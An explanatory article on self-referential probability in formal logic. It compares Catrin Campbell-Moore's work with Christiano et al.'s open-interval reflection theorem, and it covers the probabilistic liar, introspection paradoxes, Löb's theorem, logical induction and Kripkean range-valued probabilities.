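# Self-referential probability: Catrin Campbell-Moore's results compared with Christiano et al.'s "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"

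## Why can no coherent reasoner know all its own probabilities exactly?

Self-referential probability is a topic in logic and formal epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies belief with mathematical tools. It deals with sentences about their own probability, such as "the probability of this sentence is less than 1/2". If an agent's language contains such sentences, she cannot both have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and know what those degrees of belief are, though both are attractive conditions for a rational agent to meet.

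Two lines of work address how probabilities should behave in a language that can express claims about those probabilities. In March 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety, released an early draft of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. According to MIRI's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function. Catrin Campbell-Moore, a philosopher then in Munich, came to the same sentences from the philosophical literature on truth. Her first answer appeared in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), and her doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), added a second. Campbell-Moore,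 Horsten and Leitgeb (2018) worked out a version of the second answer in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, printed in 2019.

### Probabilities for sentences

Mathematicians usually attach probabilities to events, which are sets of possible outcomes. Christiano's group and Campbell-Moore instead attach them to sentences of a formal language. This lets them write a sentence about probabilities before settling which outcomes would make it true.

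Write P(φ) for the number that an agent assigns to the sentence φ. The assignment P is coherent if it meets these conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a logical truth.
- P(φ) is never negative.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever φ and ψ cannot both be true.

The agent also gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. It follows that P(not-φ) = 1 − P(φ), and that provably equivalent sentences get the same probability. The paradoxes follow from little more than these two facts.

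Coherence can also be described using models. A model is a complete way for things to be, which makes each sentence true or false. A coherent agent spreads a total weight of 1 over the models, and P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Christiano et al. define coherence this way and then give axioms that they present as equivalent: P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ), tautologies have probability 1, and contradictions have probability 0. Readers of a blog post, *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, found that they could not derive P(φ and ψ) = P(ψ and φ) from these axioms. One reader proposed adding an axiom that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. The gap affects only the axioms, not the definition by weights.

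N-additivity, also called the Gaifman condition, is a further requirement, which coherence does not include. It concerns claims that some number has a property:

P(some number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0 has F, or 1 has F, ..., or n has F).

Take a fair coin and let F hold of n if the first heads comes after exactly n tails. The probabilities that F holds of some number up to n are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with limit 1, so an N-additive agent is certain that heads will come up at some point. An agent who is merely coherent can be certain that some number has F while giving probability 0 to the claim that any number on a given finite list has it. She has put her weight on models that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Campbell-Moore cites a result of Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir that a coherent P is N-additive if and only if it comes from a countably additive weighting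 of models whose only numbers are the ordinary ones.

### How a sentence comes to be about itself

Formal arithmetic has names for numbers but not for sentences, so logicians give every sentence a code number. The quotation 'φ' stands for the numeral of φ's code, and P('φ') is an expression in the language that refers to the probability of φ. P(φ), without the quotation marks, is the number the agent actually assigns to φ. An agent can be coherent and still be wrong about her own probabilities. For example, she can give φ probability 1 while giving probability 0 to the sentence "P('φ') = 1".

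The diagonal lemma, a standard result from the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, produces self-reference from this coding. For any formula F(x) of the language with one free variable, there is a sentence δ such that Peano arithmetic proves

δ ↔ F('δ').

So δ is equivalent to the claim that δ itself has the property F. If F(x) is "the probability of x is not at least 1/2", the lemma yields the probabilistic liar π:

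π ↔ not (P('π') ≥ 1/2).

Two standard approaches keep such sentences out of the language. The first uses a hierarchy of languages, in which the bottom language cannot express probabilities, the next can express the probabilities of sentences in the bottom one, and so on. The second approach treats "the probability is at least r that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence much as "not" does. An operator still lets us write that Georgie is certain that Dan gives heads a probability of 1/2.

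Campbell-Moore objects that both approaches handle quantification badly. Her example is "Artemisa is certain that Chris has some non-extremal degrees of belief", which means that Artemisa is certain there is some sentence to which Chris gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1. An operator has to attach to a particular sentence, and the claim about Chris doesn't specify one. For a general claim, such as "all tautologies have probability 1", one could at least write out the infinitely many instances, but an existential claim has no such substitute. A hierarchy splits one notion of belief into infinitely many, each restricted to the sentences of lower levels. Expressing the claim about Chris in full requires a predicate that applies to sentences as objects. Given that predicate and basic arithmetic, the diagonal lemma guarantees that π exists.

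Ordinary situations can have the same structure. In a case that Campbell-Moore adapts from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and Alice cannot fake this. So she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. The puzzle arises only if Alice is certain of this arrangement. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational agent should never become certain of such a thing about herself. Campbell-Moore replies that this solution does not work for π, because there the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic, which the agent should not doubt.

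Self-reference can also arise by accident. Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper describes a candidate, Smith, who says on the campaign trail that he does not have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says that day. If Smith wins, his claim was partly about itself, which no rule of grammar could have detected beforehand.

### The liar and Tarski's theorem

The argument is modelled on the liar paradox. A truth predicate T should satisfy T('φ') ↔ φ for every sentence φ. For example, "snow is white" is true just when snow is white. But the diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ that is equivalent to "not T('λ')", and substituting λ for φ gives T('λ') ↔ not T('λ'). Alfred Tarski concluded in the 1930s that no consistent classical language strong enough for the diagonal lemma can define its own truth predicate. Truth for one language has to be defined in a richer one. The usual objection, which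 also appears in the essay *Infinitesimally False*, is that English speakers ask in English whether any English sentence is true.

Probability seems less restrictive than truth because it allows values between 0 and 1. Coherence alone doesn't limit the probability an agent can give π, so she can give it 0.2 or 0.9 without breaking any axiom. A contradiction arises only when her beliefs about her probabilities must also be correct.

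### The conflict with introspection

Introspection is the principle that an agent is certain of the facts about her own probabilities. For every sentence φ and every rational number r between 0 and 1:

- If P(φ) ≥ r, then P(P('φ') ≥ r) = 1.
- If P(φ) < r, then P(not (P('φ') ≥ r)) = 1.

No coherent P satisfies both clauses. Campbell-Moore's thesis has the following short proof, which uses only π and the value r = 1/2.

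Suppose first that P(π) ≥ 1/2.

1. By introspection, P(P('π') ≥ 1/2) = 1.
2. By coherence, the negation gets the rest: P(not (P('π') ≥ 1/2)) = 0.
3. That negation is provably equivalent to π, so P(π) = 0. This contradicts the supposition.

Suppose instead that P(π) < 1/2.

1. By introspection, P(not (P('π') ≥ 1/2)) = 1.
2. The sentence in brackets is again provably equivalent to π, so P(π) = 1. This too contradicts the supposition.

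Every number is either at least 1/2 or below it, so no value is left for π.

The same argument applies to Alice. If she is 70% confident of promotion and knows it, she also knows that being this confident rules out promotion, so she should be certain she won't be promoted. If she is 30% confident and knows it, she knows she has met her boss's condition, so she should be certain she will be promoted. Whatever her level of confidence, knowing it gives her a conclusive reason to have a different one.

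The proof uses only two consequences of coherence, that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities and that if a sentence has probability 1, its negation has probability 0. It does not use N-additivity. Slightly weakening the probability axioms would therefore not avoid the conflict. In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie used the conflict as an initial argument that rational degrees of belief need not be coherent.

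Christiano and his co-authors ran into the same obstacle from a slightly different principle. They wanted the symbol P to describe the function P correctly, and their first attempt was a two-way condition. For all sentences φ and all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

To refute it, take a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "P('G') < 1". Let b = 1 and let a be any negative number, so that only the upper bound matters. The *Walkthrough* gives the result as P(G) < 1 if and only if P(P('G') < 1) = 1. Since G is equivalent to "P('G') < 1", the second condition holds if and only if P(G) = 1. So P(G) is below 1 exactly when it equals 1, which is impossible because P(G) cannot exceed 1. As with π, the contradiction depends on the agent settling which side of a sharp boundary her probability falls on.

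For probability 1, the positive clause of introspection leads to a contradiction even without the other clause. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) show this in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*. They start from a minimal set of axioms for coherent probability over arithmetic, together with a rule that anything provable has probability 1. They then add the positive clause as an axiom: if φ has probability 1, then it is certain that φ has probability 1. Their counterexample is in effect G again. Suppose G has probability 1. By the new axiom, it is certain that G has probability 1, and hence certain that G is false. Coherence forbids being certain of both G and its negation, so G does not have probability 1. But G is equivalent to this conclusion, so the theory proves G, and by the rule G has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

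The negative clause also fails as an axiom. The result does not rule out a coherent assignment that happens to satisfy the positive clause, because the contradiction arises when the clause is a law of the theory and so has probability 1 itself. The converse of the positive clause is consistent with their axioms: if it is certain that φ has probability 1, then φ has probability 1.

### Trusting one's own probabilities

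An agent might lack certainty about her probabilities and still trust them. She could reason conditionally: supposing that my probability for φ is high, φ is likely. Philosophers call this deference, and they know it best from cases with two parties, as when someone defers to a weather forecaster or to the objective chances. For a threshold of 1/2 it comes to two conditions, where P(φ | ψ) is the probability of φ on the supposition that ψ:

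- P(φ | P('φ') ≥ 1/2) ≥ 1/2.
- P(φ | not (P('φ') ≥ 1/2)) < 1/2.

Deferring to oneself is a weaker requirement than introspection, because it doesn't specify how well the agent knows her own mind. Campbell-Moore proves that a coherent agent still cannot satisfy it. The proof uses a sentence π that is equivalent to "not (P('π') ≥ 1/2)". If P(π) is not 0, then P(π | π) = 1, so P(π | not (P('π') ≥ 1/2)) = 1, but the second condition requires this value to be below 1/2. If P(π) is 0, then not-π has probability 1, so we can condition on it, and P(π | not-π) = 0. But not-π is equivalent to "P('π') ≥ 1/2", so the first condition requires this value to be at least 1/2.

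The argument does not depend on the two probabilities belonging to the same agent. The same proof works if the P inside the quotation is a forecaster's probability, or the objective chance, and π is built from that P. So nobody can defer in this way to any source on every sentence of a language that can describe the source's probabilities.

Cieśliński and his co-authors, in the 2022 preprint of their article, derive a similar contradiction for exact values. They show that if the language contains sentences like G, the minimal axioms are inconsistent with the principle that P(φ | P('φ') = a) = a whenever the condition P('φ') = a has a probability above 0. This is the present-tense case of a principle of Bas van Fraassen's, on which people should defer to their own future beliefs. Van Fraassen thought the present-tense case "uncontroversial". Critics had long objected to the version about the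 future, because someone who expects to take a drug that will convince him he can fly should not defer to what he will believe tomorrow.

Caie would give up coherence. Christiano and his co-authors keep it but give up exactness. Their agent is certain that her probability lies in each open interval with rational endpoints that contains it, but she need not be certain of the number itself. Campbell-Moore's 2015 proposal gives up single values, so a sentence like π can have a range of probabilities. The revision approach in her thesis and in the paper with Horsten and Leitgeb keeps single values and classical logic, but replaces one fixed interpretation of the language with an infinite series of interpretations, each computed from the earlier ones.

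## What did Christiano and his co-authors prove about open intervals?

Christiano and his co-authors showed that a coherent agent can know each of her probabilities to any finite precision, though not exactly. Their theorem starts from a consistent theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and adds a symbol for probability to its language. Some coherent assignment P over the enlarged language then gives probability 1 to everything in T and obeys this principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

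if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Under open-interval reflection, an agent who gives rain a probability of 0.7 is certain that her probability for rain lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and in every other open interval with rational endpoints that contains 0.7.

The principle has to cover sentences that themselves mention probability, but the first draft mistakenly stated it only for sentences of the original language. A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), pointed out that an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy this version. The proof already established the stronger claim, and the group corrected the statement.

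A converse follows, with closed intervals in place of open ones:

if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

If the agent gives positive probability to P('φ') lying in the closed interval from a to b, then P(φ) does lie in that interval. Suppose P(φ) were greater than b. It would then lie in the open interval from b to 2, so the agent would be certain that P('φ') > b and would give probability 0 to P('φ') being at most b, which contradicts the assumption. The case where P(φ) is less than a is similar.

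Readers of the announcement asked whether closed intervals could work in both directions. One of the group replied that they had tried them "a fair bit" without luck. The argument about π from the previous section rules this out. If P(φ) ≥ r, the closed interval from r to 1 would make the agent certain that P('φ') ≥ r. If P(φ) < r, a closed interval ending just short of r would make her certain that P('φ') < r. These are the two clauses of introspection, which no coherent agent can satisfy.

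### A worked example

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3".

- If P(G) < 0.3, the agent is certain that P('G') < 0.3. That is G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
- If P(G) > 0.3, she is certain that P('G') > 0.3, so she is certain that G is false and P(G) = 0, again a contradiction.

The only remaining case, P(G) = 0.3, produces no contradiction. Reflection makes the agent certain that P('G') lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not whether it is below 0.3. Since G is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3", she gives probability 0.3 to P('G') being slightly below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being at or slightly above 0.3. The same argument gives the probabilistic liar π a probability of exactly 1/2. If Alice obeys the principle and is certain of her boss's rule, she must be exactly 50% confident of her promotion.

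The principle is less decisive for sentences that support themselves. Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, considered a "truth-teller" G equivalent to "P('G') > a", with a strictly between 0 and 1. The principle forces any probability above a to be 1 and any probability below a to be 0, so G can have probability 0, a or 1. Campbell-Moore gives an everyday example, adapted from the philosopher Jennifer Carr, in which you will manage a handstand if and only if you are at least 50% confident that you will. Open-interval reflection allows you to be certain of success, certain of failure or exactly 50% confident.

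### Why such an assignment exists

Let A be the set of all coherent assignments over the enlarged language that give T probability 1. A is not empty, because T has a model and an assignment can put all its weight on that model. A is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. It is also compact, which means that every sequence of members has a subsequence whose probabilities converge, sentence by sentence, to those of a member.

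The reflection axioms of an assignment P in A are all the sentences "a < P('φ') < b" for which P(φ) lies strictly between a and b. f(P) is the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to all these axioms. A member of f(P) describes P correctly to any finite precision, but may differ from P. The theorem requires a P that belongs to f(P).

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem supplies one, provided that f meets three conditions:

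1. f(P) is never empty. Take a model of T and interpret the new symbol in it as P. All of P's reflection axioms are true there, so an assignment with all its weight on this model belongs to f(P).
2. f(P) is convex. If two assignments are certain of an axiom, so is any average of them.
3. f has a closed graph. If P₁, P₂, ... converge to P, if Q₁, Q₂, ... converge to Q, and if each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), then Q belongs to f(P).

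The last condition holds because the intervals are open. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for every large enough n. For those n, Qₙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies between a and b, and therefore so does the limit Q. With closed intervals, Pₙ(φ) could approach b from above without ever entering the interval, so there would be no guarantee that Q assigns the statement probability 1.

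The sentence G illustrates this with a single number. If P(G) is below 0.3, every member of f(P) gives G probability 1, and if P(G) is above 0.3, every member gives it 0. An ordinary function that jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.3 would have no fixed point. But when P(G) is exactly 0.3, the reflection axioms do not determine whether G is true, so members of f(P) can give G any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.3.

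Readers of the draft suggested two repairs. Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces, but A has a dimension for every sentence, so the proof needs a later extension by Fan or Glicksberg. The draft also required T to be stated without the probability symbol, which would exclude, for example, any instance of mathematical induction that mentions probabilities. One reader proposed allowing any T consistent with the reflection axioms of every coherent assignment, and one of the group agreed that this looked workable.

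### Existence without computation

The proof gives no method for finding P. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists without locating it, and there may be many. No program could compute P. As one of the group explained in the discussion, a computable function cannot even give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a value above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a value below 1/2, because it would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. This obstacle comes from certainty about arithmetic, not from reflection.

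*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* (Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat, 2015) describes a distribution that is about as close to computable as possible. It can be computed with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. The distribution also reflects on the formula that defines it, whereas the original P reflects on an added symbol with no definition.

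Once the distribution is defined in T, T might prove something about it that conflicts with the reflection axioms. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat prevent this with a procedure that first searches for a proof in T that the distribution does not take some finite list of values. If it found one, it would output values of the kind that the proof excludes. A sound T therefore contains no such proof, and any finite set of reflection axioms is consistent with it. However, T can prove very little about the distribution, which they acknowledge weakens its main potential use, in agents that reason about themselves. A commenter was less worried, since an agent could still learn about her own distribution by conditioning on observations of it.

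### Certain of a shortfall that is never found

Let ε be a sentence equivalent to "P('ε') < 1", and suppose that P(ε) < 1. Then P(ε) lies in the open interval from −1 to 1, so the agent is certain that P('ε') < 1. This is equivalent to ε, so P(ε) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore P(ε) = 1.

Since the agent is certain of ε, she is certain that her probability for ε is less than 1. She is wrong, because it is exactly 1. That true value lies in the open interval from 1 − 1/n to 2, so by reflection, for each n she is also certain that her probability falls short of 1 by less than 1/n.

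This violates N-additivity as badly as possible. Let a positive integer n have F if P('ε') is at most 1 − 1/n. Any number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, and T proves this, so the agent gives probability 1 to "some number has F". Yet for every n, she gives probability 0 to "1 has F, or 2 has F, ..., or n has F". Campbell-Moore reports this failure and finds the same one in a construction by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. The argument uses only coherence and open-interval reflection, so choosing a different fixed point would not restore N-additivity.

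The agent assigns probability 1 to models that contain the extra "numbers" described earlier. In such a model the shortfall can be 1/N, where N is one of these extra numbers, so it is positive but smaller than every positive ordinary fraction.

A commenter on the announcement sketched a proof that she also gives probability 0 to every complete description of how things are. If H is any sentence with positive probability, and p is a rational number between one third and two thirds of P(H), diagonalization gives a sentence K equivalent to "H, and P('H and K') < p". The argument used for G shows that P(H and K) = p, so K divides the probability of H into two parts, each at most two thirds of P(H). Repeating the division drives the probability of any complete description towards 0.

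Christiano's group regarded the error about ε as tolerable. One of them compared it to programming, where programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers. The comparison is fair for questions like "is my probability above 0.6?", which the agent answers correctly unless her probability is exactly 0.6. It is less reassuring for claims about all numbers or some number, where an infinitesimal error makes the agent certain that some number has a property that no ordinary number has.

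### The principle is true of the agent, but she rejects it

Open-interval reflection quantifies over all sentences and all rational a and b. The enlarged language can express this general claim too. Call it R:

for every sentence φ and all rationals a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1.

The agent satisfies the principle that R expresses, yet she gives R probability 0. We can see why by using a stronger form of the diagonal lemma to choose a sentence ε that is identical to "−1 < P('ε') < 1".

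1. Apply R to ε, with a = −1 and b = 1. If −1 < P('ε') < 1, then P('−1 < P('ε') < 1') = 1.
2. The sentence inside the outer quotation is ε itself. So R implies that if ε is true, then P('ε') = 1.
3. But if ε is true, then P('ε') < 1. So R implies that ε is false.
4. The agent gives ε probability 1, so she gives R probability 0.

She remains certain of each particular fact of the form "a < P('φ') < b" that reflection requires, but she rejects the general rule connecting those facts because of her tiny mistake about ε.

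Christiano asked whether some weaker principle could be both true of an agent and certain for her. A principle about expected values can be. It requires the agent's average estimate of her own expectation for a quantity to equal that expectation. A second application of Kakutani's theorem, published in December 2015, gives an assignment that satisfies this condition and gives probability 1 to the claim that it does. But the condition is much weaker, because large errors can cancel. An agent with P(π) = 1/2 could give probability 1/2 to each of "P('π') = 0" and "P('π') = 1". Her average estimate would be correct even though she had ruled out the true value.

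### Trust in a successor

Christiano's group wanted a reasoner that can trust its own conclusions, or those of a successor with the same mathematical abilities. Ordinary proof does not allow this, because of Löb's theorem of 1953. The theorem is that if the theory T proves □θ → θ, where □θ stands for "T proves θ", then T already proves θ.

The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to "□L → θ". L is like the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". The proof assumes that T proves □θ → θ.

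1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, since it can check the proof. From L and □L it derives θ. T can itself carry out this reasoning, so T proves □L → □θ.
2. By the assumption, T proves □L → θ.
3. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. Hence T proves □L, and by step 2 it proves θ.

So T can prove "if T proves θ, then θ" only when it can prove θ itself. Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving it acceptable, and is deciding whether to build a successor. It cannot foresee every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. The AI may be able to prove this if the successor uses a weaker theory, but Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so if the successor uses the same theory. Each generation would therefore have to use a weaker theory than the one before.

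Maurmann traced what becomes of Löb's argument under open-interval reflection. Let L now be equivalent to "if P('L') > 0, then P('θ') = 1".

1. Suppose P(L) > 0. By reflection, the agent is certain that P('L') > 0.
2. Together with L, this implies that P('θ') = 1. So she gives "P('θ') = 1" at least as much probability as L, which is more than 0.
3. By the converse with closed intervals, P(θ) = 1.

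So if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1, which is what L says about the agent. At this point in the classical proof, T proves L. The agent cannot take the corresponding step, because to be certain of L she would have to be certain that either P('L') is exactly 0 or P('θ') is exactly 1, and reflection never gives her certainty about exact values. If P(θ) is below 1, then P(L) = 0, so she rejects L even though what it says is true of her. She can therefore trust her judgments about closed intervals without being forced to believe every θ.

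MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits the idea to Christiano and says it was developed over a series of workshops. Yudkowsky recalled that the group spent a week proving that version after version could not work, until one seemed to succeed the day after the workshop was due to end. The announcement did not present the obstacle to trusting successors as solved. There was still no version of the theory that specifies P computably, and no worked account of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

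### Why reflection does not settle what to do

A commenter on the announcement soon found a decision problem in which coherence and reflection do not determine the agent's choice. Let G be equivalent to "P('G') < 0.1", so that P(G) = 0.1. Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. Action B pays 5. Since G is 90% likely to be false, A seems to be worth 9 on average. But the agent compares payoffs conditional on her taking each action.

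Suppose she is certain to choose B, so that her probability for choosing A is 0. She may still believe that this probability is positive but infinitesimal, as she believed of the shortfall with ε. She can then have any beliefs she likes about G conditional on A. If she thinks G is more than 50% likely conditional on A, then A looks worth less than 5 and she chooses B, as she expected. The commenter's assignment seems to break none of the conditions, because reflection constrains her overall probabilities but not those conditional on something she is certain not to do.

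Another commenter, who had run into similar problems, doubted that it would help to strengthen the requirement so that the agent's beliefs conditional on A also satisfy reflection. Those beliefs would have to represent her as someone for whom choosing A made sense, which conflicts with her having chosen B for good reasons. The commenter suggested that she instead evaluate each action's payoff without conditioning on taking it. In games with several such agents, their choices would then form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only her own strategy.

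Another weakness of Christiano's logic is that it fails the procrastination paradox, according to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*. In this paradox, each agent in an infinite line can press a button or leave it to the next, and all of them want someone to press it eventually. An agent who trusts her successors can reason that one of them will press it, so she need not. If all of them reason this way, nobody ever presses it.

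The post gives the argument for reflective oracles, a device derived from that logic for programs that reason about programs like themselves. Let Bₙ be the claim that agent n or a later one presses the button, and suppose agent n must press if Bₙ₊₁ has probability below 1. If some Bₙ had probability below 1, so would Bₙ₊₁. Agent n would then press, which would make Bₙ certain, a contradiction. So every Bₙ has probability 1. No agent then has to press, and it is consistent that none does. As in the case of ε, there is certainty about the general claim that someone presses the button, although no particular agent presses it.

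Some readers of the post doubted that this matters outside infinite settings. If there is a last agent, she has nobody to rely on and will press. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, suggested restricting the agents' goals so that they care little about events far enough in the future, and then trying to prove that they act well.

### Giving up the single fixed assignment

Logical induction, introduced in 2016, is another approach to self-knowledge, and it is computable. It uses a sequence of probability assignments, one for each day, instead of a single assignment. These improve as the reasoner works through more mathematics. The probabilities behave like prices in a market for sentences. The main requirement is roughly that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited amount.

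The reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities is then approximate and improves over time. If a probability lies well inside an interval, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that it does. For a daily version of the liar, "today's probability for this sentence is below 0.3", the probabilities converge to 0.3, as open-interval reflection requires. The reasoner also comes to trust its later opinions, so on the supposition that it will later find a sentence likely, it already considers the sentence about that likely. However, its probabilities are guaranteed to be coherent only in the limit and may be incoherent on any given day.

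Researchers also ask whether such a property tiles, meaning that it carries over from an agent to the successors it builds. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that a desirable property will not generally tile in isolation. Proving that it tiles requires using other features of the agent, and those features must tile as well.

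## What changes if some sentences get a range of probabilities instead of a number?

Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper gives ordinary sentences exact probabilities but lets a sentence like π have a range, such as from 0 to 1. An agent can then be certain of her exact probabilities for ordinary sentences, and π no longer produces a contradiction. However, some logical truths lose their probability of 1.

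The construction extends the theory of truth in Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975). Kripke evaluates sentences in stages. Ordinary facts settle whether "snow is white" is true. That settles T('snow is white'), which then settles the claim that T('snow is white') is true. The liar sentence λ never gets a truth value, because evaluating it would require having evaluated it already. Every sentence of arithmetic is true or false, so any gaps come from the truth predicate, as the handout *Kripke's Theory* notes.

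### Evaluating sentences world by world

To evaluate a claim about probability, we also need to know what the agent thinks of other ways things could be. Campbell-Moore therefore starts from a probabilistic modal structure, which consists of:

- a set of possible worlds;
- the ordinary facts at each world, with the same standard arithmetic everywhere;
- for each world w, a measure m_w, which distributes a total weight of 1 over the worlds and represents the agent's beliefs at w.

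Game theorists use very similar structures, called type spaces, to model what players believe about each other.

Campbell-Moore's example is an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball at random and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. The model has three worlds, one for each colour. At the yellow world, the probability measure puts all its weight on that world. At the blue and red worlds, it puts 1/2 on blue and 1/2 on red.

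The obvious rule defines the probability of φ at w as the weight m_w gives to the worlds where φ is true. This works for claims about the ball but can fail for π. In a structure with only one world, π has probability 1 if it is true, which makes it false, and probability 0 if it is false, which makes it true.

Campbell-Moore avoids the circle by proceeding in stages, as Kripke does. At each stage and each world, the procedure accepts a sentence, rejects it (which means accepting its negation) or leaves it unevaluated. It begins with every sentence unevaluated and applies these rules:

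- The ordinary facts at w settle the sentences that mention neither truth nor probability.
- The procedure accepts T('φ') at w if it has already accepted φ there, and rejects T('φ') if it has already rejected φ.
- It accepts "φ or ψ" if it accepts at least one of the two, and rejects it if it rejects both. "Some number has F" works like an infinitely long "or". These are the strong Kleene rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene.
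- It accepts "P('φ') ≥ r" at w if m_w gives weight at least r to the worlds where it has already accepted φ.
- It rejects "P('φ') ≥ r" at w if m_w gives weight more than 1 − r to the worlds where it has already rejected φ.

Suppose that m_w gives weight 1/3 to each of three worlds, and that the procedure has accepted ψ at the first, rejected it at the second and left it unevaluated at the third. It accepts "P('ψ') ≥ 0.3", since 1/3 is more than 0.3. It rejects "P('ψ') ≥ 0.7", because even if it accepted ψ at the third world, the weight would be only 2/3. It leaves "P('ψ') ≥ 0.5" unevaluated, because the answer depends on the third world. At this stage, the probability of ψ ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

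### Why the procedure ends without contradiction

The procedure may add verdicts at each stage but never withdraws one. Both clauses for probability depend on whether some set of worlds has enough weight, and further verdicts can only enlarge that set. Under the other rules, too, further verdicts never overturn earlier ones. After all the finite stages, the procedure combines the verdicts reached so far and continues. Because the pairs of a world and a sentence form a set, the procedure eventually reaches a stage that adds nothing new, which is a fixed point.

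The fixed point is also consistent. The procedure could both accept and reject "P('φ') ≥ r" at the same world only if it had already accepted φ at worlds with total weight at least r and rejected φ at other worlds with total weight more than 1 − r. These weights would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. So if one stage contains no contradiction, neither does the next.

Starting from nothing yields the least fixed point, but there are others. One can accept a truth-teller equivalent to "its probability is at least 1/2" from the start, and the rules will preserve that verdict. *An Order-Theoretic Approach to Kripkean Theories of Probability and Truth*, a conference abstract, derives the existence of fixed points from a general theorem about order-preserving operations. The argument covers fixed points besides the least one and rules besides strong Kleene.

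### The urn and the single world

Let B be the sentence "the ball is blue". The procedure evaluates B and the agent's beliefs about it in three stages:

1. It accepts B at the blue world and rejects it at the other two.
2. At the blue and red worlds, it accepts "P('B') = 1/2".
3. At the same two worlds, it accepts that this last sentence has probability 1.

The agent is thus certain of her exact probability for B. Every sentence expressible with probability operators gets an exact value after finitely many stages in the same way. So do some sentences that involve the liar. For example, the procedure accepts "0 = 0 or λ" everywhere because it accepts "0 = 0", so the sentence gets probability 1.

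A structure with a single world represents an agent who knows all the ordinary facts. In this structure, the procedure can accept π only after rejecting "P('π') ≥ 1/2", which requires it to have rejected π already, and it can reject π only after accepting it. It does neither, so π stays unevaluated and its range is 0 to 1. Every sentence in this structure has probability 0, probability 1 or the whole range, and the sentences with probability 1 are exactly those to which T applies.

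A range can also be narrower than 0 to 1. In the urn example, π stays unevaluated at all three worlds. At the blue world the procedure accepts "B or π" because it accepts B, but at the red world it leaves "B or π" unevaluated. An agent who knows only that the ball isn't yellow therefore gives "B or π" a probability between 1/2 and 1.

Campbell-Moore then "closes off" the result to get an ordinary classical model at each world. In that model, "P('φ') ≥ r" holds if the procedure accepted it and fails if the procedure rejected it or never evaluated it. T('φ') works the same way, and classical logic determines the truth values of the remaining sentences.

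In the closed-off model, π is true but T('π') is false. The procedure never accepted "P('π') ≥ 1/2", so that sentence is false and its negation, which is equivalent to π, is true. T('π') is false because the procedure never accepted π either. "P('π') < 1/2" is also false, because it requires not-π to have a probability above 1/2. So when a sentence has a range, "not at least 1/2" can hold without "less than 1/2" holding.

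### Introspection with a truth predicate

Campbell-Moore restates introspection as follows:

- If it is true that the probability of φ is at least r, then the agent is certain that it is.
- If it is true that the probability of φ is not at least r, then the agent is certain that it is not.

In symbols, the first clause is T('P('φ') ≥ r') → P('P('φ') ≥ r') = 1. The original principle had no T in front, and it led to a contradiction because one of its two clauses always applied to π. In the closed-off model, neither restated clause applies to π. "P('π') ≥ 1/2" does not hold, so T does not apply to it. Its negation holds, but T does not apply to the negation either, so the second clause is not triggered.

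The restated clauses hold if, at every world, the agent gives weight 1 to the worlds where she has the same measure, as she does in the urn. This is because if the procedure accepts "P('φ') ≥ r" at one world, it accepts it at every world with the same measure, and those worlds have weight 1. In her thesis, Campbell-Moore also shows that the clauses are satisfied by exactly the structures where, for every set A of worlds, if m_w(A) is at least r and less than q, the agent at w is certain that the weight of A lies in that interval. These are also the structures in which ordinary introspection holds for probability operators, which Campbell-Moore considers a very strong argument for the restatement.

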